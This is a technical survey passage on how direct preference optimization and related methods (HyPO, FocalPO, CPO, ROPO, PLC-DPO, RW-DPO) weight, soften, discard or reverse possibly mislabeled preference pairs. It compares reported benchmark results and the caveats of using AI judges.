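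A softer target is the wrong way to handle disagreement caused by annotators' mistakes. If two of five annotators misread the question about February 2023, a target of 0.6 teaches the model to be unsure how many days the month had. It would be better to show the annotators one another's reasons and let them correct their labels. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude ratings that express no real preference, such as those for the reply to "Hello", or give them less weight.

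Upweighting makes sense only when informed annotators agree with one another and the model still favors the other response. Three matching votes are weak evidence of such agreement. If half of the suspect pairs split annotators 60–40 and the other half split them 90–10, then 28% of the pairs on which all three annotators agree would still be 60–40 pairs. With five annotators, 13% would be. Annotators' reasons can strengthen the evidence. If five people have each done the arithmetic for the price-cut pair and reached the same result, the model is almost certainly wrong to prefer the longer answer.

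## Should pairs the model ranks wrongly get more weight?

Giving wrongly ranked pairs more weight probably helps when their labels are reliable and DPO gives them little weight only because of the reference model. This approach has much less support when training on other pairs has moved the policy away from the label. Researchers have tried both raising and lowering the weight of wrongly ranked pairs, and both changes beat ordinary DPO, partly because the two methods define a wrongly ranked pair differently.

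### The case for more weight

DPO measures a policy's progress relative to the reference model, so a pair's weight can shrink while the policy still favors the rejected response. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. In their example, β is 1, and the log-probability margin is −3 under the reference model and has risen to −1 under the policy. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but the DPO margin is −1 − (−3) = 2. This lowers the pair's weight from 0.5 at the start of training to σ(−2), or 0.119.

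Their method, HyPO, treats any negative reference margin as zero:

m = β × (policy margin − max(0, reference margin))

In the example, m is now −1, so the weight rises to σ(1), or 0.731, about six times its previous value. The weight falls to 0.5 only when the policy gives the two responses equal probability. Pairs with a positive reference margin keep their ordinary DPO weight, whereas SimPO drops the reference model for every pair.

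At the start of training, HyPO also gives pessimistic pairs a higher loss than other pairs and a weight above one half.

The size of the effect depends on β. The last two rows of the table use a reference margin of −47, about one standard deviation in Yang and colleagues' measurements.

| β | Reference margin | Policy margin | DPO weight | HyPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1 | 0.119 | 0.731 |
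| 0.1 | −47 | −20 | 0.063 | 0.881 |
| 0.01 | −47 | −20 | 0.433 | 0.550 |

The change is drastic at 0.1 and mild at 0.01. Yuan and colleagues tried both values and kept whichever gave the lower validation loss.

A better reference model would not remove the problem, since even an aligned one leaves about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs pessimistic.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) also focuses on pairs the model ranks wrongly, but does so by adding a penalty. For each prompt, the method stores the response that the reference model produces by always choosing the most likely next token. It penalizes that response only while the policy gives the pair's rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. If the label is wrong, the penalty may suppress a good answer.

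### How much clipping contributes

In the cleanest test of HyPO, Yuan and colleagues trained the same version of Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback with DPO and with HyPO, changing only the clipping. HyPO won 55.9% of head-to-head comparisons on AlpacaEval's prompts. It ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO (coincidentally the same number as the win rate), so it made only about a tenth fewer ranking errors. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the win rate is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of prompts. But they trained each method only once, so we can't tell how much results vary between runs.

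The paper's main result is an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, across four starting models with three scores each. The average absolute gain is 8.9 percentage points. Relative gains look large when the baseline is low. On Arena-Hard, for example, one Mistral model went from 7.9% to 13.9%, a 76% relative improvement.

Besides clipping, the method behind that result uses a reference model already trained with SimPO and subtracts a further 10 from every pair's log-probability margin, an offset the researchers call a home advantage. Their ablation on two Llama 3 models shows how much each part adds to the average AlpacaEval score.

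| Version | Points above ordinary DPO |
|---|---|
| Clipping only | 4.7 |
| Clipping and home advantage | 4.8 |
| Clipping and better reference | 7.4 |
| All three | 8.9 |

Clipping alone provides a little over half of the gain. The ablation doesn't test the better reference and home advantage together without clipping, so clipping might add less than 4.7 points when the reference is already better.

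Because HyPO uses summed log-probabilities, some of the extra weight goes to pairs that are pessimistic only because the chosen response is longer. With β at 0.1, the VPN pair would have a weight of almost 1. Weighting such pairs heavily could just teach a model to write longer responses. The results for Mistral 7B Instruct hint at this. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 16.5 points higher with HyPO than with DPO, but only 3.8 points higher after adjusting for length. The other three models still gained 8.6 to 10.4 points after the adjustment.

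Yuan and colleagues warn that HyPO assumes labels are generally reliable, and that it may amplify severe label noise where the reference model ranks a pair correctly and the label is wrong. In their numerical example, the weight would be 0.731 whether the label was right or wrong.

The danger is probably smaller than in methods that select pairs by high loss. Raw likelihood is a poor guide to quality, so pessimistic pairs may not contain many more wrong labels than other pairs. HyPO may therefore raise the weight of right and wrong labels in nearly their original proportions. But it would also keep training on wrong labels that DPO would have left only partly learned.

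### Is the low weight a mistake?

Yang and colleagues argue that pessimistic pairs break the link between DPO and the older method of reinforcement learning with a reward model. If the chosen response's reward is higher by Δr, the policy with the best trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference model has

policy margin = reference margin + Δr / β

With a reference margin of −20, a β of 0.1 and a Δr of 1, the best policy margin is −10. Reinforcement learning would stop there, with the policy still favoring the rejected response. DPO would keep increasing the policy's advantage over the reference, but more and more slowly. Between the reference margin and zero, the loss falls but the ranking stays wrong. Yang and colleagues call this region the undesirable solution space.

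Their further claim, that the two methods have the same objective if and only if no pair is too pessimistic, does not hold. The proof uses the full distribution of votes to show that the methods agree, but a single label per pair to show that they differ. With one label per pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as m grows, whatever the reference margin is, so DPO would overshoot the reinforcement learning optimum on every pair. If the data instead contains enough votes to show how people divide, the best value of m is Δr, which gives the policy margin in the formula above for every pair, pessimistic or not.

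A wrong ranking can be an intended result of keeping the model close to the reference model. Whether to correct it depends on whether the label is more reliable than the reference model's tendencies. If the reference model only tends to assign higher probability to short texts, there is little reason to preserve that tendency, but correcting the ranking may not improve the trained model's answers much either.

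Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimization, or CPO, which requires each pair to reach an extra margin:

loss = −log σ(m − γ × [1/π_ref(chosen) + 1/π_ref(rejected)])

The term in brackets is large when the reference model assigns the responses low probability. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels doesn't change it, so it doesn't single out pessimistic pairs. It also can't work as written for ordinary responses, because a 200-token response with an average log-probability of −1 makes it about 7 × 10⁸⁶, far too large for m to matter. The experiments presumably used a rescaled version. With average token probabilities and the paper's γ of 0.25, the extra margin for the earlier example pair, whose average log-probabilities are −1.0 and −1.2, would be a manageable 1.5.

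The table compares DPO and CPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using AlpacaEval win rates adjusted for length. The last three rows use the reference models the team deliberately made worse.

| Reference model | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 26.6% |
| Trained on 20% of the rejected responses | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| Trained on 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| Trained on 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

A newer judge scored the last three rows, so they can't be compared with the first. Within each row, CPO's advantage is far larger when the reference model is bad, which supports the idea that DPO stays too close to a poor reference. This is weaker evidence for upweighting wrongly ranked pairs in particular, because CPO sets a higher target for every pair, and DPO with a smaller β might have narrowed the gap.

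Yang and colleagues also tested DPO with negative reference margins set to zero, the same clipping HyPO uses. It scored 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO with the same judge. They don't report that judge's score for ordinary DPO with the undamaged reference, so these results don't show whether clipping helped. They did not test their second proposal, E-CPOC, which is algebraically identical to a smoothed version of HyPO.

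### The case for less weight

Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely corrects the reference model's wrong rankings. Yuan and colleagues concluded from this that wrongly ranked pairs need more weight, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *FocalPO* that training should concentrate on pairs the model can already rank correctly.

FocalPO multiplies each pair's DPO loss by p^γ, where p is σ(m) and γ is 0.05. The pair's weight in the gradient becomes

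(1 − p) × p^γ × (1 + γ log p)

| DPO margin m | DPO weight | FocalPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| −7 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

FocalPO changes the weights less than the paper's description suggests. Ordinary DPO gives a pair with m at −3 about 20 times the weight of one with m at 3, and FocalPO still gives it about 15 times as much. FocalPO's weight peaks when m is about −2.2 and falls below its value at zero only when m is below about −7. Liu and colleagues used a β of 0.01 for their Mistral model, so m would reach −7 only if the policy's log-probability margin fell 700 below the reference margin. Most pairs presumably stayed in the range where the two methods differ little.

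FocalPO nevertheless scored higher than DPO. On AlpacaEval, its length-adjusted win rate was 54.7% to DPO's 48.2% with Llama 3 8B Instruct, and 22.5% to 20.6% with Mistral 7B. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 1.5 and 0.7 points, respectively. When Yuan and colleagues included FocalPO among their baselines, it beat DPO in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 2.4 points on average.

Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite emphasis. They multiplied the loss by (1 − p)^γ, which favors wrongly ranked pairs, and the resulting model did worse than ordinary DPO. But this change was much stronger than the one in FocalPO, because they set γ to 1 here and to 0.05 in FocalPO. It raises the weight at m = −3 only from 0.95 to 1.05, while it cuts the weight at m = 3 from 0.047 to 0.004. The model may have done worse mainly because models still need some training on pairs they already rank correctly.

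### Why both can beat DPO

HyPO and FocalPO mostly change the weights of different pairs. HyPO changes a pair's weight when the reference margin is negative, and FocalPO has its main effect when the DPO margin is negative. The table shows three pairs with β = 1.

| Reference margin | Policy margin | DPO margin | DPO weight | HyPO weight | FocalPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
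| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| −3 | −5 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

If training raises the policy margin from −3 to −1, FocalPO counts the pair as correctly ranked and doesn't change its weight, while HyPO increases the weight. If training lowers the margin from 3 to 1, FocalPO counts the pair as wrongly ranked even though the policy still favors the chosen response. The two methods change a pair's weight in opposite directions only when the reference model disfavored the chosen response and training has made the policy disfavor it even more.

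This distinction also fits what we can infer about a label from its DPO margin. Both teams trained for a single epoch, so the policy had learned only from other pairs when it reached a given pair. A positive DPO margin means those other pairs moved the policy toward the label, which is some evidence that the label is right, so HyPO's extra weight seems reasonable. A negative margin means they moved the policy away from the label. The label may be wrong, or it may correct a bias in the rest of the data, as with the price-cut pair in a dataset that usually rewards length. FocalPO's lower weight makes more sense for such a pair until someone has checked it.

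A developer could combine the two approaches by clipping the reference margin only for pairs with a positive DPO margin and giving less weight to pairs with a strongly negative DPO margin. Liu and colleagues leave combinations with other losses to future work.

Changing the weights also changes the size of the updates and how far the policy moves from the reference model, which could explain part of either gain regardless of which pairs get more weight. HyPO makes updates larger and FocalPO makes them slightly smaller, so the best learning rate may differ. Both teams tuned the learning rate in at least some of their experiments, but only over a few values.

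### Why studies of difficulty conflict

Studies that select pairs by difficulty before training also reach opposite conclusions. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that pairs with a large difference in reward train better reward models and better DPO policies. *Less is More* (2025) also favors large differences, and combines several estimates of the difference because a single reward model is noisy. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* instead favors pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps, and trains on 10% of each of four datasets.

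In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to separate mislabeled pairs from hard ones by assuming an oracle reward model, whose scores count as the truth. They defined an easy pair as one with a large reward gap. Training on easier pairs consistently gave better results for reward models, DPO and the reinforcement learning method GRPO, and the advantage was largest for small base models. The easiest 20% of the data often matched or beat the full dataset, with a fifth of the training compute. Easier pairs still did better when the researchers added noise to the reward estimates.

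If the oracle also decides which response is chosen, no pair is mislabeled, so wrong labels can't be the only reason that close pairs train models less well. Wrong labels may still add to the problem. Gao and colleagues found that difficult pairs did more harm in UltraFeedback, which has known label errors, than in their cleaner dataset.

The oracle study does not count against HyPO, though, because the model can rank a pair wrongly even when the pair has a large reward gap. For example, Wibisono and colleagues would call the vaccine pair easy, but HyPO would give it extra weight.

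*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) uses yet another definition, in which an example is hard if the base model usually fails at it. Training with GRPO on the hardest 10% of reasoning problems improved performance by up to 47%, while training on easy ones improved it by 3% to 15%. GRPO samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is right, none scores above the average, so there is nothing to reinforce. A program can also usually check the answers to reasoning problems, so a failure seldom means that the label is wrong. The result is therefore a poor guide to preference pairs with one unverified vote.

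*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues, shows that outside reward margins and the model's implicit margins often rate the same data in contradictory ways. The paper uses both to measure how far the model's current margin is from the one it should reach. A pair would rank high if a separate reward model scores the chosen response clearly above the rejected one and the policy doesn't yet. This is a better reason for extra weight than a wrong ranking alone, because the reward model provides a second check on the label. Like reducible holdout loss, though, it depends on a second model that doesn't share the same mistakes.

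### How much AI judges can settle

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that a form of win rate is the only evaluation of a generative model that respects both the preferences in the data and how common different prompts and responses are. These studies therefore use a suitable kind of measure, but a win rate reflects the judge's preferences, and AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use versions of GPT-4 as the judge.

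GPT-4 also labeled UltraFeedback. If it wrongly preferred a confident answer when labeling, a GPT-4 judge will probably prefer similar answers in the test. A method that gives those labels more weight can then score better because its model has learned the mistakes. Suppose the extra weight changes a model's answers to 100 prompts, and careful people would prefer the new answer on 45 and the old answer on 55. If the AI judge agrees about those 45 but also prefers the new answer on 20 of the other 55, the new model wins 65% of the comparisons.

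One of HyPO's results partly avoids this problem. Yuan and colleagues also trained on HelpSteer2, which people labeled, and the full recipe had a length-adjusted win rate of 22.3%, compared with 16.2% for DPO. The gain therefore doesn't depend on GPT-4's labels, although a GPT-4 model still judged the answers.

Comparing scores across papers doesn't show which method is better. For Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with ordinary DPO, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score is 48.2% in the FocalPO paper, 40.9% in the HyPO paper and 25.1% in the CPO paper. These baseline differences are larger than any gain the three teams report for that model with an ordinary reference. The choice of judge may matter too. CPO with the same γ scored 26.6% with the original judge and 34.0% with GPT-4.1, though the average length of its answers also changed.

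The effects are smaller on tests with checkable answers. Compared with DPO, FocalPO raised the average of six standard benchmarks from 69.6 to 69.9 for Llama 3 and from 60.9 to 62.7 for Mistral, but it lowered Llama 3's score on grade-school math from 75.4 to 72.6. CPO raised strict accuracy on IFEval, which uses programs to check whether a model followed instructions, from 34.0% to 35.1%. These tests measure only part of what preference training is meant to improve, but a judge's bias can't inflate the scores.

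The win rates are reasonable evidence that GPT-4 prefers answers from models trained with HyPO or FocalPO to answers from models trained with DPO. But they don't measure how much harm extra weight does when labels are wrong, because GPT-4 may make the same errors as the labels. For a better test, researchers could take pairs that experts have checked, reverse a known share of the labels, including realistic mistakes on close pairs, and train models with DPO, HyPO and FocalPO, tuning each method equally carefully. They could then count how many of the wrong labels each model learned and how many hard but correct pairs it still got wrong, and have people compare the models' answers without knowing which method produced them.

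## Should suspect pairs be discarded, softened or reversed?

Reversing a group of suspect labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. Detectors seldom reach that precision on real preference data, so softening or discarding is usually safer. Several recent methods reverse labels during training, with large reported gains, but much of the improvement seems to come from something other than corrected labels.

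### The break-even point

Suppose 100 similar pairs each have a 30% chance of being mislabeled. At the start of DPO every pair has a weight of one half. About 70 pairs push the policy in the right direction and 30 push it in the wrong one, so the net effect is that of 40 correct pairs. If labels are wrong with probability p, the average signal per pair is

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

If each suspect pair has probability p of being mislabeled, keeping the labels gives an average signal of 1 − 2p per pair, discarding the pairs gives 0, and reversing the labels gives 2p − 1. Keeping the labels is best when p is below one half, and reversing them is best when it is above. Near one half, the choice makes little difference on average, and chance matters more. With 100 pairs and p at 0.45, keeping the labels has the same expected effect as adding 10 correct pairs, but the standard deviation is also about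 10, so roughly one such group in six would push the policy the wrong way.

Wrong labels also limit how far training goes. Let m be the DPO margin in the right direction. Correct labels raise it with a weight of σ(−m) and wrong ones lower it with a weight of σ(m), so the average push is

(1 − p)σ(−m) − pσ(m) = 1 − p − σ(m)

If the policy can't tell the mislabeled pairs from the others, m stops rising when σ(m) equals 1 − p. With p at 0.3, m stops at about 0.85. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for pairs on which honest annotators differ. If 90% of people prefer a response and noise reverses 20% of the labels, the best DPO policy gives that response a 74% chance of winning. The noise reduces the response's lead over an even split from 40 points to 24, multiplying it by 1 − 2 × 0.2.

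The table applies the rule to the experiment with ten reward models by Wang and colleagues at Fudan University, treating GPT-4's verdicts as correct.

| Average margin of the group | Share of labels wrong, p | Signal if kept | Signal if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 500 pairs | 0.836 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| Near zero | 0.456 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Highest 500 pairs | 0.044 | 0.91 | −0.91 |

The rule favors reversing the lowest group and keeping the highest, and the choice matters little for the middle one. But GPT-4 may share some biases with the reward models. If it were wrong in 40% of its disagreements with the labels in the lowest group, p would be about 0.50 and reversing the group's labels would gain nothing.

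### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that a wrong lesson does as much harm as a right one does good. If it does k times as much harm, keeping a pair is worthwhile only when (1 − p) − kp is positive, or p < 1 / (1 + k). Reversing it is worthwhile only when p > k / (1 + k). If k is 3, it is best to keep pairs when p is below 25%, reverse them when p is above 75%, and discard the rest. A larger k may suit pairs about dangerous requests, where one wrong lesson could outweigh several right ones.

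Estimates of p are often too rough to show whether suspect pairs should be reversed or kept. If careful judges re-label 25 suspect pairs and find 15 wrong, the estimate is 60%, but the true figure could easily be from about 40% to 80%.

A correct label can also harm a model that lacks the capacity to learn from it. Some of the hardest pairs in Gao and colleagues' experiments, such as sums with 15-digit numbers, had a p of zero and still seemed to make a 7-billion-parameter model worse. Discarding such a pair may help, but reversing it would be a mistake. The rule also doesn't apply when neither direction is right.

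### Softening every label equally

The simplest methods assume one flip rate, ε, for the whole dataset. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, uses the softened loss for contested pairs but gives every pair the same target:

(1 − ε) × [−log σ(m)] + ε × [−log σ(−m)]

cDPO's softened labels stop the policy from becoming too confident, but they don't undo the effect of wrong labels. Flips at rate p have already multiplied the average signal by 1 − 2p, and at the start of training cDPO multiplies it again by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate it assumes. If both rates are 20%, the signal falls to 0.6 of its original size and then to 0.36.

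Robust DPO, or rDPO, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

{(1 − ε) × [−log σ(m)] − ε × [−log σ(−m)]} / (1 − 2ε)

When ε equals the true flip rate, the label errors cancel on average, so the expected loss matches DPO's on clean labels. rDPO doesn't identify which labels are wrong. It pushes harder than DPO on every pair, including those whose labels the policy strongly contradicts. The table gives the gradient weights with ε at 0.2. A negative weight pushes toward the rejected response.

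| DPO margin m | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 |

Luo and colleagues compared these methods on UltraFeedback with 10%, 20% and 30% of labels reversed at random, and gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. Ordinary DPO won an average of 40.7% of comparisons against a model trained with DPO on the data without planted flips, while rDPO won 45.3% and cDPO 36.8%. Liang and colleagues found the same order for Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels reversed, where rDPO scored 83.2%, DPO 82.7% and cDPO 58.9% against an older OpenAI model. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), cDPO's ranking accuracy fell from 63.5% to 55.3% when 40% of labels were wrong. Uniform softening therefore seems to offer little protection, and a developer with real data wouldn't know the true flip rate.

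Results for "rDPO" need care because the name doesn't always refer to the same method. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for cDPO's loss. The paper's own method, γ-PO, softens pairs individually. It sets a lower target margin for a pair whose two responses have similar rewards, which mildly reduces the pair's weight. For a pair with a reward gap of 0.1, lowering the target from 1 to 0.5 reduces the weight from 0.71 to 0.60.

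Combining γ-PO with SimPO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of Qwen 2.5 7B from 34.1% to 39.0%. However, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) found in *PLC-DPO* that γ-PO won 49.7% of comparisons with ordinary DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. Its worst result, 42.5%, was better than the worst result of any other method they tested. Gentle softening was therefore relatively safe in these tests but brought no average gain.

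### Discarding pairs and reusing their contents

ROPO trains in rounds and, after each one, discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. Its loss also gives less weight to pairs that the policy strongly contradicts. In the main setting, the weight is about 1.00 when the margin m is 0 and 0.39 when m is −3, and it never falls below 0.25 for more negative margins.

How well dropping high-loss pairs works depends on the loss used to rank them. In a test on summaries with planted errors, reversed labels made up 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO loss and about 34% of those with the highest DPO loss. By the 1 − 2p rule, the high-ROPO-loss pairs have a signal of −0.2, so dropping them helps slightly, but the high-DPO-loss pairs have a signal of 0.32, so dropping them removes more good supervision than bad.

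ROPO reuses the prompts from discarded pairs. It samples new responses from the model and pairs each one with each of the two originals, always treating the original as better. It then adds the candidate pair with the lowest loss to the dataset. This avoids deciding which original response was better, but it assumes that both are better than the new ones. That will often be false if the model is stronger than the one that wrote the original responses.

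The next table adds ROPO's parts one at a time, for Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback.

| Version | No planted flips | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Loss and discarding | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Loss, discarding and new responses | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

With 40% of labels reversed, the softer loss added 3.7 points and discarding added 1.7. These figures don't support Liang and colleagues' claim that discarding is the most effective part. The new responses helped most when the data had no planted errors.

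Discarding looks worse on clean data. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on a sample of Nectar, a fairly clean preference dataset, and compared each method with DPO trained on the same data. ROPO, which always drops a fifth of the data, won only 25.9% of comparisons with the original labels but 69.3% when they reversed 30% of them. Part of that rise comes from DPO doing worse on the noisier labels, and they ran ROPO themselves, so its settings may not have suited the dataset. Still, dropping a fixed share of the data can hurt performance when few labels are wrong.

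MixDPO, the method in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, first runs DPO on the pairs with larger score gaps, from largest to smallest. It then drops the comparison for the remaining pairs and trains the model to imitate only their chosen responses, as in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers' reason is that DPO on two similar responses can reduce the probability of both, while imitation directly raises the probability of the chosen one.

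This also limits the harm from a wrong label, because imitating the slightly worse of two good birthday messages does little damage. But if both responses are bad, the model learns to write a bad response, so the method suits pairs whose responses are both good and close in quality.

The amount of imitation matters a lot. The table compares DPO with MixDPO on Llama 3 8B at three cutoffs. A pair counts as close if its score gap is below the cutoff.

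| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| MixDPO, gap below 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, gap below 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, gap below 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

MixDPO's best cutoff sent about a tenth of the data to imitation. The highest cutoff sent about half, and the resulting model won fewer comparisons than the starting model. Even the best version scored lower than DPO on Arena-Hard, with 16.6% against DPO's 20.4%. MixDPO chooses pairs for imitation by the judge's scores, not by the model's disagreement with the label, so these results don't show how imitation would work on pairs the model strongly rejects.

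### Sorting pairs into clean, flipped and tied

PLC-DPO treats each label as possibly clean, flipped or tied, and changes the training of the pair accordingly. It works in four steps:

1. Calculate the pair's DPO margin m, subtract the recent average margin, and divide by the recent standard deviation. The result, z, shows how the pair compares with others in the training data.
2. Turn z into three weights that add up to one. A high z favors "clean", a low z favors "flipped", and a z near zero gives "tied" its largest share.
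3. Mix three losses in those proportions. One is the DPO loss, one is the DPO loss with the label reversed, and one penalizes a large margin in either direction.
4. Blend this mixture with ordinary DPO. The mixture counts for more when one of the three weights is clearly dominant, and not at all during the first 7% of training.

Cho and colleagues don't report the starting weights of the three states. If these are equal, a pair half a standard deviation below average counts as 11% clean, 70% flipped and 18% tied under their main settings. If the average margin and the standard deviation are both 0.4, for example, such a pair has an m of 0.2 and counts as mostly flipped, even though training has moved the policy toward its label. When the three weights are equal, the fourth step gives the pair ordinary DPO training, without softening.

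Across the 57 combinations, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO trained on the same data. The next best method averaged 55.5%. Cho and colleagues call this method rDPO but cite a paper on length-regularized DPO for it, so its result may be little evidence of how well the noise-corrected rDPO performs.

| Training data | Combinations | PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|
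| Golden HH | 15 | 74.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7% |
| Nectar sample | 14 | 50.6% |
| ORPO mix | 7 | 50.2% |

The largest gain came on Golden HH, where the chosen responses are so much better that few labels can be wrong, so correcting labels is unlikely to explain that gain. Without Golden HH, the average is 55.6%.

Most of these scores also come from one reward model. When Cho and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to 80 prompts in the Vicuna benchmark, PLC-DPO's win rate was 61.3%, compared with 76.9% from the reward model.

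Ablations suggest that reversal matters more than the tied state. The averages below cover four benchmarks, with Qwen 2.5 1.5B trained on UltraFeedback without deliberately flipped labels.

| Version | Average win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0% |
| No tied state | 57.6% |
| Lower weight for uncertain pairs, no reversal or ties | 53.4% |
| No reversal | 51.6% |
| No initial DPO period or confidence check | 48.9% |

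These results come from single training runs, and in a separate test with three seeds the standard deviation on Vicuna was 7 points. Still, a loss of more than 7 points averaged over four benchmarks is hard to dismiss as noise.

Reversing a pair during training, however, differs from reversing its label beforehand. The reversed DPO loss weights each pair by σ(m). When m is −3, ordinary DPO pushes toward the label with a weight of 0.95, while the reversed loss pushes away from it with a weight of 0.05, so reversing the pair is almost the same as discarding it. When m is −0.2, the reversed weight is 0.45. Reversal therefore has most of its direct effect on pairs whose margins are only slightly negative. Cho and colleagues used a β of 0.01, so most margins were probably small, which would give most reversed pairs a substantial weight.

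PLC-DPO may work partly by making the policy more confident in what it has already learned. It pushes above-average margins up and below-average margins down, which could sharpen preferences even when no labels are wrong. The confidence term in Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments had a similar effect and also improved results.

### Does PLC-DPO find the flipped labels?

The evidence is inconsistent. Cho and colleagues reversed 20% of labels and report an AUROC of 0.731, which is the chance that a reversed pair gets a higher flipped weight than an untouched one. Guessing would give 0.5. But in another test, where they planted the errors in hard pairs, the AUROC was only 0.493 at the same flip rate. Errors in hard pairs are presumably harder to find, which may explain the difference.

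In the hard-pair test with 5% of labels reversed, the method marked 26% of all pairs as most likely flipped. It gave the reversed pairs an average flipped weight of 0.07 and the others 0.28. With 30% reversed, it marked half of all pairs. Reversing the marked labels is useful only if most of them are wrong, which is unlikely in the 5% test, even though UltraFeedback has errors of its own.

The weight on the tied state rises only slightly with human disagreement. On MultiPref, it averaged 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they were divided, and 0.100 when most called the pair a tie. With thousands of pairs in each group, these differences are statistically clear but too small to change training much. When Cho and colleagues tested pairs with exactly equal scores, the flipped weight rose from 0.127 to 0.194, while the tied weight rose only from 0.084 to 0.094. The method mostly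 handled real ties by treating them as more likely to be reversed.

### Learning how reliable each label is

Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO uses FA-DPO's loss but replaces the flip probability with 1 − w, where w is the pair's reliability weight. The label counts in full at w = 1, has no effect at 0.5 and is fully reversed at 0. Unlike FA-DPO, RW-DPO estimates w from how strongly the policy contradicts the label.

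A penalty keeps RW-DPO from treating every disagreement as a bad label. The penalty applies as soon as a pair's weight w drops below 1, so pairs that the policy accepts or only mildly rejects keep a weight of exactly 1. It levels off as w falls further, so in some settings the weight can reach 0 if the policy strongly rejects the label. Unlike PLC-DPO, RW-DPO doesn't subtract the average margin, and a pair can lose weight only if the policy disagrees with its label.

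In the language-model experiments, RW-DPO could not reverse any label because the chosen settings kept w at or above 0.54. At w = 0.54, a pair with m = −3 has a gradient weight of about 0.008, compared with 0.95 in DPO. RW-DPO therefore softened most suspect pairs and nearly discarded the most extreme ones.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs, with three seeds. They measured win rates against DPO models trained without planted flips, so a model that scores 50% is as good as those. The last two columns show how much of each method's total correction fell on reversed pairs.

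| Labels reversed | DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO | PLC-DPO correction on reversed pairs | RW-DPO correction on reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% | – | – |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% | 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 30% | 51% |

Even when 30% of their labels were wrong, both methods outperformed DPO trained without planted flips. But PLC-DPO's correction was no more likely to apply to a reversed pair than to any other, and its win rates were just as good. Luo and colleagues calculated the correction from the final model, so it may have been better targeted earlier in training. Still, finding the wrong labels doesn't seem to be the main reason these methods outperform DPO.

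Results from a single epoch are consistent with this. With no planted flips, DPO won 37.8% of comparisons against the two-epoch models, while PLC-DPO won 48.5% and RW-DPO 48.8%. The gain of about 11 points on unaltered labels could come from correcting UltraFeedback's own errors, sharpening the policy's preferences, or learning faster.

The win rates also conflict with ranking accuracy. With 30% of labels reversed, DPO ranked 65.3% of clean test pairs correctly and RW-DPO 61.2%. The win rates come from a reward model and the test labels from GPT-4, so it isn't clear which measure better reflects what people would prefer.

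RW-DPO identified suspect pairs too imprecisely to justify reversing their labels. It reduced the weight of about 30% of the reversed pairs and 11% to 13% of the others. Reversed labels made up 24%, 40% and 50% of the suspect pairs at the three flip rates. By the 1 − 2p rule, keeping the suspect pairs' labels as given would produce signals of 0.52, 0.20 and 0. UltraFeedback's natural errors would lower these signals somewhat, but softening was still a sensible choice.

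Reversal worked better in simulations where errors affected only clear-cut pairs. With settings designed for reversal, RW-DPO corrected 27% of the errors when they could affect moderately clear pairs and 85% when they affected only the clearest. In each case, 98% or 99% of the labels it reversed had been wrong. But when Luo and colleagues tuned the method on clean validation data, it mostly softened suspect pairs instead, because reversing even a few correct labels did more harm than reversing a wrong one did good.

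### When a model corrects its own lessons

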